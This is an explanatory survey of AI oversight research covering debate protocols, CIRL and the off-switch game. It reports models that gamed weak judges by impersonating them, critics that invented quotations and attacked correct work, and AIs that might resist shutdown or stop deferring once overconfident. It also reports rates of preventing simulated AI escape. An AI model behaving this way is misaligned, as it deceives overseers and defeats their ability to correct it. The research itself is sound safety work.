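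Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to recursion but gave the opponent an easier job. It has to say how likely each part is to be true, without having to find the false one. The prover, Alice, and the estimator, Bob, play as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice splits the claim into q subclaims.
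3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim alone.
4. Alice picks a subclaim on which she thinks Bob is wrong, and says whether his probability is too high or too low.
5. They split that subclaim in the same way, and continue for d rounds. A person judges the last subclaim.

In the last round Alice earns, and Bob loses,

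a(h − p),

where h is 1 if the person judges the subclaim true and 0 if not, p is Bob's probability, and a is 1 if Alice called p too low and −1 if she called it too high. (She can also call it about right, which makes a zero.) Earlier rounds have smaller rewards. They compare Bob's probability for a claim with the probability that his figures for its parts imply, so contradicting himself costs him points. Alice also gets a small reward at the start, which is larger on average the more Bob's probability favours her answer.

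Suppose Alice splits the false claim that the plan is safe into ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither player knows which. In ordinary recursive debate, Bob would have to guess, and would pick a true subclaim nine times in ten. Here he can say that exactly one subclaim is false and that each has a 10% chance of being the false one, which implies that the plan is unsafe. Alice will probably pick a true subclaim, and his 90% estimate that it is true will be only 10 percentage points too low. If she hides the error among ten parts again, he will be off by only about 1 percentage point in the next round, so she has little to gain.

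#### Stable and unstable arguments

The protocol has a cost for honest provers, because Bob can also cast a little doubt on every part of a correct argument. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only arguments that can survive small doubts. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a split "ρ-stable" if, whenever each sub-answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong,

P(the conclusion changes) ≤ ρε.

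Suppose two-thirds of studies support a drug, and the claim is that most do. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If each study has at most a 4% chance of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a 16% chance of changing.

The treatment plan is much less stable if it is safe only when all 200 pages are correct, which makes ρ 200. Even if each page has only a 0.5% chance of being wrong, the plan could be certain to contain an error. Mathematical proofs also fail the condition because one false step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the protocol for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

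#### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts:

- If Alice can answer every question in her tree and her splits are ρ-stable, she can expect to earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) by playing honestly, whatever Bob does.
- However Alice plays, there is a strategy for Bob that limits her average reward to P(her answer is correct)/ρ^(d+1) + η. Giving Bob more computing power makes η smaller.

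The limit on Alice's reward holds even if her argument is unstable, so a dishonest Alice cannot gain by making an unstable argument. An honest Alice may still lose if her argument is unstable.

Alice answers more than 1 − 5ε of the questions correctly if two requirements are met. Training must come close enough to an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob responds as well as he can, and each of the two conditions on her arguments must hold on all but a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions. With ρ = 4, five rounds (d = 5) and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees more than 95% accuracy, but each condition may fail on only about 2.4 questions in a million. That is a demanding requirement for medical questions and even more so for moral ones.

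Alice needs enough computing power to answer every question that comes up in her tree. Bob's strategy needs a circuit whose size grows as

q · 2^(3q) · n · d² / η²,

where n is the length of the question and each step of the circuit may consult Alice's model. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe Bob's effort as comparable to Alice's, but this is reasonable only if q is small. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 when Alice splits claims in two, and about a billion when she splits them in ten. In the 95% example, 1/η² adds a factor of about 170 billion. These figures come from an upper limit, so Bob may need much less.

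The proof also gives no way to train Bob, because it constructs his strategy by repeatedly correcting his probabilities against the true answers, which nobody has. Barnes praised the formal work but did not think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem. She was originally concerned that honest arguments can be long and fragile too, and this protocol rejects such arguments.

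Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, tried to train both players, using copies of a one-billion-parameter language model. The models debated answers to questions about long passages, and stronger models judged the final subclaims. The protocol consistently failed to produce truthful reasoning, because the players either exploited the estimator's weaknesses or settled into debates that revealed nothing. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what training can find, and argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. Their evidence for this is limited, because models this small may be unable to split a claim well or estimate a probability. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to give a valid number. They also trained the estimator for accurate probabilities instead of using the protocol's zero-sum reward.

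### A limit on what any protocol can do

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) found a simpler protocol for the same class of questions in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Alice splits a claim into parts and answers them. If Bob objects that the conclusion is too sensitive to small errors, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, he picks a part at random, with more important parts more likely to be picked, and the debate continues on that part.

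Suppose Alice says that 66 of 99 studies support the drug, when most do not. At most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. Bob has about a one in four chance of picking a false one, even if he knows nothing about the studies. Over five levels, his chance of ending on a false claim is at least 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 debates would give him a 95% chance of catching her, whereas the full tree has 9.5 billion questions at the bottom. If she had said that 50 of the 99 studies support the drug, one false claim would be enough to change the result, so Bob could object and win even if she was right.

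In this protocol, honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. The guarantee holds for every question, not just on average. This should make training easier than with the earlier protocol.

Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if its only information about human judgement comes from people's answers. When every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and all the questions at the bottom are different, Bob and the judge together need roughly ρ^d human judgements. Suppose a plan has 200 parts, each with 200 details, and every detail must be right. Then ρ^d is 200², or 40,000, which is the number of details in the plan. Better debate rules alone cannot reduce this number much. A protocol would have to exploit limits on Alice's computing power, or use information about how people reach their judgements.

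Removing the second debater does not avoid this problem either. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) designed methods in which a single AI proves its answer to a person. When the person's judgements may contain errors, the methods require the task to be robust, meaning that a small fraction of wrong answers cannot change the result. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) uses the same definition. Chen, Kalai and Xi suggest making a task more robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. But if 100 people checked each of the plan's 200 pages, 51 people with the same blind spot about one page could still reverse the conclusion, with just 51 wrong answers out of 20,000.

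### How much the judge has to read

Checking the error can take very little work, even though finding it may take a lot. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) defines "debate query complexity" as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the debate together, to be sure of the right verdict.

Their main technique is cross-examination. Alice writes out every step of a calculation, and Bob points to a step that does not follow. If there are s steps, the judge needs to read log₂ s bits to identify that step, then three more for its result and two inputs. For a calculation with about a million steps, this is 23 bits. The judge can skip the rest, just as the patient's doctor could check one line on page 143 without reading the other 199 pages.

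They prove that the questions a judge can settle by reading a number of bits proportional to log n, where n is the question's length, are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with extra advice that depends only on the question's length. If every part of the question can affect the answer, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, so the number of bits can't be reduced much further.

These results assume debaters with unlimited computing power, so Bob always finds the false step. They therefore do not conflict with the limit Li and colleagues proved on the number of judgements needed when Bob has to search. The count also treats reading one bit as the unit of effort, although one human judgement about a drug might take an hour. The paper leaves debaters with limited computing power and questions about human values as open problems.

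Experiments have not yet shown that deep recursion helps. *When does debate help a weak judge?* reports that, in tests on code and logic, most of the benefit came from the critic's first message, and removing the later replies left the judges' accuracy essentially unchanged. The tests did not cover whether later replies help during training.

### Can people split real questions?

In the 2018 amplification experiments, a hand-written program split the algorithmic puzzles, so they did not test whether hard judgements can be split into parts that people can check. Ought, a research organisation, studied this with people in an experiment published in 2020. It wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about film reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. Participants exposed some false claims by spotting implausible steps. But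 they often disagreed about whether a step was valid, which made the method unreliable even for short arguments.

A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 in which people split open-ended questions and checked the parts as amplification requires. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* cites evidence that splitting questions can make a model's stated reasoning more faithful, but in October 2026 it still listed as an open question which tasks can usefully be split.

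John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, argues that companies' and governments' long experience of dividing work already shows that people are bad at dividing most intellectual problems, without the need for new experiments. He expects amplification to have the same trouble because it would be made of models that imitate people. He also thinks that the approach needs the large majority of real problems to divide well, so a steady supply of counterexamples would be enough to show that it fails. He is more optimistic about mathematics, and accepts that competitive markets divide some work successfully.

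Critics replied, much as Christiano and colleagues had argued for amplification, that organisations outperform individuals and that copies of one AI should cooperate better than employees. Their examples included chip factories, which have billions of components, and the core of the Linux operating system, which has tens of millions of lines of code. Another participant pointed out that a tree of questions does not let information pass between its branches. Someone designing a car revises each part as the others change. In the patient's case, the doctor who sets the doses and the doctor who schedules the blood tests would likewise need to adjust their plans to each other's.

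Both sides mostly discuss whether divided work produces good results, but for oversight, dividing the work must also expose deliberate errors. Chip factories and software projects can test their products to see what fails, but a doctor cannot try a treatment plan a thousand times before approving it. Wentworth's demand that most problems divide well may be too strict, since people could refuse to rely on AI for the rest, though they would then lose its help on many of the questions where they most need it.

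### Do value judgements split at all?

The patient could accept each part of a plan on its own and still reject the whole plan. Suppose the plan is a weekly infusion, a strict diet, an alarm for a pill at three in the morning, and a ban on travel. Each measure gives her 3 units of benefit and takes away 2 units of comfort, so she would agree to any one of them alone. But each pair takes away a further unit, because each measure makes the other harder to bear. Separately, the four measures would give her a net 4 units, but the six pairs take away 6, so the whole plan leaves her 2 units worse off. With 200 measures, there would be 19,900 pairs to ask her about, and more than 1.3 million groups of three.

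A limited search found no experiment on whether approval of the parts predicts approval of the whole. The theory does not cover this problem either, because Li and colleagues assume that everyone agrees in advance on a rule for combining the parts, and that the rule gives the right answer for the whole whenever the answers to the parts are right. For a factual claim, the rule might be to accept what most studies find. For the patient's plan, the rule would have to include how much worse the diet feels when she is also tired from the infusions, which is part of what the AI is trying to learn.

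Barnes and Christiano found a similar problem with questions of fact. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that together gave a false impression, and the honest debater could not object because it had to pick one claim to challenge, and each was true. They added a question to each round about which answer was better given everything said in that round, so that debaters could argue about the overall impression. The patient could answer a question like this about her plan, but she would be judging the whole plan again, which splitting was supposed to make unnecessary.

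Some values can be split into parts that are easy to check when the question is whether to reject a plan. If missing her grandchild's wedding would make any plan unacceptable, a debater can defeat a plan by pointing to the travel ban, which she can quickly confirm. Showing that a plan is acceptable is much harder, because it must contain nothing she would refuse. For a plan with 200 parts, the ρ used for factual claims is 1 for rejecting the plan and 200 for approving it. Debate therefore seems better suited to finding reasons against a plan than to showing that she would want it.

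In CIRL, θ can describe how much she values a whole course of treatment, so her values don't need to be split into parts. An AI could describe an ordinary week under each of three plans and ask her to choose, while debaters check the descriptions against the plans. But a description short enough to read in one sitting would leave out most of the two hundred pages. The debaters could check every sentence in it and still not know whether it omits a detail that would have changed her mind.

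## Does debate keep a weaker judge reliable during training?

A system that learns a patient's values from her verdicts will learn the wrong ones if an AI can fool her. Suppose the AI ends its summary of a treatment plan by falsely claiming that her doctor has approved it, and she accepts the plan for that reason. Training reinforces whatever gets her to accept a plan, so the false claim could soon appear in every summary.

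The danger grows as the AI becomes more capable than the person judging it. Researchers usually study this with a small AI model as the judge and a larger one as the debater. Carro and colleagues found that debate affects people and AI judges differently, so the small model is an imperfect substitute for a person, but it can give far more verdicts than people could.

### Mixed results from 2022 to 2024

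Early experiments mostly tested whether reading a debate helps a judge pick the right answer. In 2022, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long stories. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) found that when only the debaters could see the story, judges did better with debates between skilled people than with a single adviser. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported a similar benefit with AI debaters. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), which used weak AI judges, found smaller and less consistent gains when the debaters had no hidden text. None of these experiments offered direct evidence about training. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* did train debaters, and the judge became more accurate as they became better at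 winning. The researchers first had to train a better judge because an earlier AI judge had believed a lone adviser about 90% of the time, as Julian Michael explained in a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*. The researchers also assigned the sides that the debaters argued, so the experiment could not show whether debate makes an AI's own answers more accurate.

### Training against a frozen judge

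*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published by a Google DeepMind team in August 2026, addresses that question directly. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen throughout. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The larger model began slightly below that level and soon overtook it. Each debate had four steps:

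1. A generator reasons privately and writes a solution.
2. A critic reads the solution, reasons privately and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is right.
4. The generator's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r.

The generator and the critic are the same model with different instructions, so training in either role changes the weights that both use. The team compared three methods: debate, training on the judge's verdicts without a critic, and training on the true answers. In the first two, it used the true answers only to measure the results.

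To measure the judge's reliability, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a judge that is always right and about 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)).

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge accepts. TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. In an invented example, 70 of 100 solutions are right, and the judge accepts 63 of these and 9 of the wrong ones, which gives an MCC of 0.61. If the generator learns tricks that make the judge accept 68 right solutions and 27 wrong ones, the MCC falls to 0.15, even though the generator gets 95 solutions accepted instead of 72.

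When the generator was trained without a critic, its reward kept rising while the judge became steadily less reliable, and the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the share of correct solutions levelled off near its peak.

| Training signal | Peak accuracy on problems not used in training |
|---|---|
| Judge's verdicts without a critic | 72.6% |
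| Judge's verdicts after a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the performance gap between training on the judge's unaided verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain was only 2.1 percentage points, from three runs without a critic and four with one. The team calculated a 99.9% probability that debate had the higher peak, but says this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

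The lasting accuracy matters more than the higher peak. Developers training an AI to advise patients would have no answer key for checking when accuracy had peaked, so they could easily train it for too long. That mistake is less harmful with a method that holds its accuracy.

#### What the generator learned instead of mathematics

Without a critic, the generator learned to insert comments written as if they came from the judge or the critic. It did this in about 90% of cases 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With a critic, the generator did not learn to insert such comments, though it still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

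Skill at winning approval also carried over to new problems more easily than skill at mathematics. When the team used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers got worse at new problems by much more than the model trained on the judge's verdicts. The team suggests this happened because a judge's weaknesses stay much the same from one question to the next, while the mathematics changes. A patient could have a similar weakness if she trusts any plan that claims her doctor's approval, because the same false note would persuade her whatever her illness.

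Two simpler remedies failed. In one, the judge chose the better of two solutions. The generator learned to exploit these comparisons faster than it exploited verdicts on single solutions. This is a concern for value learning because reward models often learn from comparisons. In the other, the generator wrote its solution in short numbered steps that the judge could check in turn. Accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell faster than in ordinary training. This suggests that small steps alone do not protect a weak judge, though it did not test amplification because the judge had no assistants.

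### Longer debates and shorter critiques

The team then weakened the judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than 50 words. Its reliability declined faster, but letting the generator answer the critique brought accuracy close to the level the original judge had reached with a critique alone. In preliminary tests, the original judge gained nothing from this extra turn, probably because a single critique was already keeping it reliable.

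The arguments were poor. In debates before the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the generator of misreading the question. In the three-turn version, the generator answered with bold text, capital letters and accusations of its own. Even so, the judge focused more on the mathematics when the debate included this reply.

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares the critic to a defence lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible, whatever the truth. It allows the critic to lie as long as its attacks push the generator towards better answers, because users receive only the generator's opening answer. This reasoning is less reassuring when a system learns values from a person who reads the debates. A critic that invents a side effect might improve the next draft of the plan, but it could also frighten the patient into a choice she would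 not otherwise make.

The critic's dishonesty also threatened training. In early runs without a word limit, critiques grew much longer, the critic won on almost every problem and accuracy collapsed. The team therefore set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words in different runs. They think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless designers impose restrictions like these.

A word limit can also keep out useful criticism. In 150 words, a critic could point out that two drugs both slow the heart, but might not have room to explain why the combination is dangerous only at certain doses in someone with weak kidneys.

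Another experiment suggests that the critic's ability to find errors was not the main obstacle. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong reasonably well when the team rewarded it for doing so, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict. The judge may have been too inconsistent to provide a clear training signal, or it may have changed its verdict too rarely. In the patient's case, an AI might likewise detect that a plan is unsafe but have difficulty persuading her.

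The team also told the generator to give wrong answers. Training overcame the instruction, with or without a critic, and accuracy recovered to about its usual peak, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a false answer. This is a fairly mild test, since a model might not give up a harmful goal it acquired through training as readily as it gives up an instruction.

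### When accuracy rises but the judge gets worse

Another team trained debaters on mathematics problems at about the same time, with less reassuring results. According to the Google DeepMind team, the generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with false criticism. It attacked correct and incorrect solutions alike in harsh language, and the judge rejected more and more of the correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution until the last turn, then attacked it when the generator could no longer reply.

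The trained model's accuracy can rise even as the judge gets worse, because training depends on the difference in reward between right and wrong solutions. Suppose, with invented figures, that the judge first accepts 90% of right solutions and 40% of wrong ones, and later accepts 30% and 5%. If half the solutions are right, the judge's accuracy falls from 75% to 62.5%. But right solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones, so training can continue to favour right solutions.

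The same decline could do more harm to a system that learns values. If alarming critiques led the patient to reject 70% of the plans that suited her, the system might still learn that she preferred those plans to unsuitable ones. But if it treated her rejections as her true preferences, it could conclude that she would rather have no treatment. The combined design therefore needs reliable verdicts as well as an improving generator.

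The two teams explain the critic's behaviour differently. The DeepMind researchers point out that the other team's model could already solve most of its problems before training began. They think this led the other team to weaken the model by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (fragments of text). Their own model still had a lot to learn about both solving and criticising. The other team blames the rules, under which the critic always gains from a rejection, faces no penalty for lying and speaks last.

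Those rules cannot be the whole explanation, because the DeepMind critic had the same incentives and also spoke last in the main experiment. Length may be part of the explanation. The other team's critics could write several hundred words per turn, and the DeepMind critics dominated the game when they had no word limit. But length does not explain everything either, because accuracy collapsed in DeepMind's unrestricted runs and kept rising in the other team's. The experiments also used different models, problems and training methods, and nobody has isolated the factor responsible.

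Training can also fail because the debaters learn almost nothing. In Guan and Hou's prover-estimator experiment, the prover's behaviour barely changed during training. Larger models, with three and eight billion parameters, did not learn reliably either. The largest took four days to complete 120 rounds of training, which shows why few groups have tried such experiments.

### Does the critic have to learn?

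Arcadia Alignment, a research group, looked for a cheaper way to study debate training. Its 2026 experiments imitated training by selecting among answers that a model had already written. Suppose there are N answers, ranked from worst to best by the judge's score. The researchers imagine drawing n of them at random, with replacement, and keeping the one that the judge likes best. The chance of keeping the answer ranked k is

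(k/N)ⁿ − ((k − 1)/N)ⁿ.

With 50 possible answers, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being selected if n is 1 and an 18% chance if n is 10. A larger n therefore simulates stronger training to please the judge. The researchers can select critiques in the same way, favouring those that do the most damage to the answer.

The study used 28 questions in three areas: programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. This took more than 52,000 model calls per question and cost about $500. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, was the judge in the main tests.

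Selecting the solutions the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on the programming questions. Adding an ordinary critique prevented this, and critiques also reduced exploitation of the judge on the formal proofs. A reply from the solution's author raised accuracy further on programming and puzzles but lowered it on proofs. Selecting the most damaging critiques made no significant difference on average. Some of the benefit might have come from the extra text alone, so another test replaced the debate with more room for the author to think. Debate did better on programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better on proofs.

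These results seem to conflict with preliminary runs by the Google DeepMind team, in which a frozen critic did no better than no critic. One possible reason is that Arcadia's method treats each question separately, so a generator cannot carry a trick from one question to the next, as DeepMind's generator did when it learned to impersonate the judge. A frozen critic might catch occasional errors but fail against a habit the generator develops during training. Arcadia does not consider its result conclusive, because its questions may have been too easy, or its selection too weak, to show the benefit of a stronger critic.

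### When a critique improves the verdict

A critic can protect training only if the judge makes good use of what the critic writes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* examined this with five pairs of models on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. One model wrote a solution and defended it. In debates, a critic could then agree or disagree. A weaker judge decided whether the solution was right. The table compares debate with letting the judge hear only the model that wrote the solution. The judge's score averages how well it identifies right solutions and how well it identifies wrong ones, so a judge that accepts everything scores badly.

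| Debater and judge | Task | Change in judge's score, in percentage points | Correct verdicts in which the judge checked the work itself: without critic → with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% → 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% → 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) | 82% → 31% |
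| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% → 53% |

The gain for the largest Qwen pair fell to 7.3 points when the judge had simpler instructions. In the three successful pairs, the rate at which judges accepted wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while they rejected correct solutions about as often as before. This matters for training because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake.

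In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no clear advantage, and the judge tended to summarise its objections without testing them. The researchers treat this pattern as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

Even the successful judges had limited independence from the critic. Their scores ended up within about 3 points of the critic's own, which suggests that a judge may gain most of the critic's skill but also share many of its mistakes. This could become a problem during training. The critic in these tests was free to agree, so its disagreement was informative. The DeepMind critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions and often conceded early in training, but it rarely did so by the end because its reward came from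 rejections. Designers would need to test a critic throughout training as well as before it.

Ranaldi and Ranaldi (2026), in *Agentic Oversight via Dialectic Reasoning*, used a weaker judge's verdicts to train the stronger models. Their debaters argued only for answers they believed, and debated only when they disagreed. Across six tasks, debate did better than a single expert model, and the verdicts were a useful training signal. Letting models argue for what they believe may avoid some of the false criticism that critics produce when they must always attack.

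### How large can the gap be?

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how oversight changes as the overseer falls further behind. They rated models on the Elo scale, which chess players use. If the overseer's rating at a task is G and its opponent's is H, the overseer wins with probability

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400)).

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent wins half the time, and one rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of the time. In debate, the judge is the overseer and wins by choosing the correct side. More capable judges did better on three of four sets of questions, but more capable debaters did not defeat the judge more often. Engels and colleagues expected the result for debaters because each debater faces an opponent that improves along with it.

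They also studied chains of oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees the next. This resembles recursive reward modelling. Smaller steps are each more likely to succeed, but every step has to succeed. Suppose an overseer has a 400-point advantage at the task against an equally capable AI, and each point of general ability adds one point at the task. A single step to an AI that is 400 points more capable then succeeds 50% of the time. Two steps of 200 points succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four steps of 100 points succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together.

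Engels and colleagues estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time when the AI under oversight was 400 points ahead of its overseer in general ability. The rates were 13.5% for finding a hidden traitor in the party game Mafia, 10.0% for detecting malicious code and 9.4% for preventing a simulated escape by an AI. All four rates were lower when the AI was stronger still. Debate had the highest rate, but a judge guessing between two sides would also be right half the time. Engels and colleagues used prompted models and assumed that debaters would really oppose each other, so the results do not show how the rates would change if training taught debaters to exploit the judge or collude.

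### An answer key for a person's values

Most of these experiments used tasks with known answers, because researchers needed to know when a judge had accepted something false. None of the main studies tested whether the AI had learned a person's values. Mistaken verdicts are harder to measure in that case, because an MCC compares verdicts with the truth. If the patient's verdict is the only evidence of what she wants, there is nothing to compare it with.

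In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the DeepMind researchers hope to extend debate training to tasks without clear answers. They suggest using a more powerful AI judge, which takes no part in training, as a substitute for known correct answers. Such a judge might notice that a treatment plan misstates the risks of a drug, but it would have no special knowledge of how a particular patient weighs comfort against length of life.

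The design also gives individual preferences no direct role. People express their values by writing the rules of the debate and auditing the results, while an AI judge evaluates the answers. A rule could make the generator ask about the patient's priorities, but checking what it learned would still require evidence that the debate had not influenced.

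## Does the AI stay uncertain about what people want?

An AI that is unsure whether a patient would accept a treatment plan has a reason to ask her, and to stop if she objects. It has much less reason to do either once it is sure, which matters if nobody can fully check what it has learned about her values. CIRL's main claim to safety depends on the AI staying uncertain, and combining CIRL with debate or amplification could change how sure the AI becomes.

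### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, modelled the choice as a very small CIRL game. A robot is considering one action and has three options:

- It can act at once, which bypasses the human.
- It can propose the action and wait, so that the human can either allow it or switch the robot off.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.

As in other CIRL games, only the human knows what the action is worth to her.

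Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once yields −2 on average. A perfect human would allow the action only when it is good, so asking her yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. If she makes the wrong choice 20% of the time, asking yields

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2,

which is still the best option. Now suppose the robot becomes 99% confident that the action is good. Acting yields 9.7, but asking the fallible human yields only 7.88, because she would block a good action one time in five. The robot therefore stops asking. With these payoffs, the change comes at a confidence of about 89%.

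Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that asking a perfectly rational human is never worse for the robot than acting without asking or switching itself off, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has a reason to defer only if the human never makes mistakes. The proof depends on the robot treating the human's decision as evidence about what the human wants. If the robot thought the off switch was pressed at random, asking would never be better than both alternatives.

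A robot is sometimes right not to ask a person before acting. For example, a driverless car taking a toddler to nursery should not offer the child an off switch. A robot is dangerous when it is more confident than the evidence justifies, but making it as uncertain as possible does not solve the problem. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, and extra uncertainty reduced its usefulness more when it had more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extended the analysis to any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and showed that the robot's choice depends on five statistics.

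### What a debate verdict could do to the uncertainty

In the original game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about her goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned that a robot with other sources might disable its off switch, learn what it needs and then decide for itself. Debate would be another source. The following argument is based on the rules of the two methods, and a limited search found no experiment that tests it.

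Suppose the AI starts out 60% confident that a plan suits the patient, with the same payoffs as before. Her doctor then judges a debate about the plan and rules in its favour. If the AI assumes that such verdicts are right 98.5% of the time, its confidence rises to 99% and it goes ahead without showing her the plan. If the verdicts are really right only 80% of the time, its confidence should have risen only to 86%. Assuming that her mistakes are independent of the doctor's, acting would then be worth 5.7 and asking her 6.3, so the AI should have asked.

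Debate training gives the AI little reason to prevent this. A debater that wins earns the same reward whether it was 55% or 99% sure of its case, so it gains by admitting doubt only if the judge favours debaters who do so. Forecasters are often scored under rules that encourage them to report their actual confidence. One such rule deducts (q − x)² points for a stated probability q, where x is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Someone who is 70% sure then expects to lose 0.21 points by saying so and 0.30 by claiming certainty. But applying this rule to claims about the patient's values would require knowing x, which the system is trying to find out.

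An opposing debater offers some protection because it can win by exposing doubts that the first debater hides, but it also has a reason to exaggerate them. Prover-estimator debate goes further by making one player state probabilities, though these are only as good as the human judgements used to score them. A designer could also pass on the judge's confidence with the verdict, for example by counting repeated votes, but a judge with a fixed bias might cast the same wrong vote every time.

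Amplification has no reward for winning, and a model that imitates people can learn to express doubt as they do. But each summary may lose that doubt. If each level of a six-level tree kept a caveat such as "she has not said how she feels about hospital" 90% of the time, the caveat would reach the top only 53% of the time.

### Fully updated deference

Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that uncertainty would keep an AI open to correction, even if it handled its evidence properly. His objection is called "fully updated deference". Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and includes an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-invented CIRL.

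An AI needs some rule for inferring what people want from what they do, and the rule will probably be imperfect. Once the AI has gathered all the evidence worth gathering, it will settle on whatever goal the rule implies and will no longer gain by deferring to people. The AI can foresee this, so if it expects to learn the rest of what it needs, it may do better by its own standards to resist being switched off, finish learning and then act. In the article's example, an AI with a faulty rule concludes that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It is uncertain about the colour, but asking about that would not correct its mistaken belief that people want the paperclips.

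The patient's case shows how this differs from ordinary overconfidence. Suppose the AI is 99.9% sure that a plan suits her and believes that she chooses wrongly 20% of the time, independently on each occasion. Each objection she makes divides the odds that the plan suits her by four. After four objections, the AI's confidence falls to about 80%, low enough for it to defer. But if the AI has never considered that she might care about her grandchild's wedding, and every set of values it has considered favours the plan, it would attribute each objection to error, however many she made.

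Russell replied that the paperclip example works only because the AI starts by giving zero probability to what people really want. An AI with broad starting probabilities would act cautiously, ask permission and keep observing. If it ruled out a person's exact values but settled on something very close, she might still get 99.9% of what she could have had, probably far more than she could achieve alone. He also rejected the complaint that a rule for learning values just moves the problem up a level. He argued that writing an algorithm for square roots is progress over guessing them, and that an AI that searches for human values makes the task easier in the same way.

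Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain. He thinks any rule people can currently state would lead the AI to settle on a goal far from human values. A perfect rule would produce an AI that did what people wanted, but the AI still would not let them change the rule.

According to Astral Codex Ten, the crux is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that no evidence would correct. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof suggests that it could, even if the AI considered every possible set of values. It is less clear how much harm would follow, because that depends on how bad the results of pursuing a slightly wrong goal would be, and neither man offered evidence about that.

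### Small changes that break the guarantee

Freedman and Gleave (2022) make a less ambitious criticism in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*. They accept the off-switch theorem but examine how much its assumptions matter by changing three of them in turn. They call an AI corrigible if it gives the human the chance to switch it off and obeys when she does.

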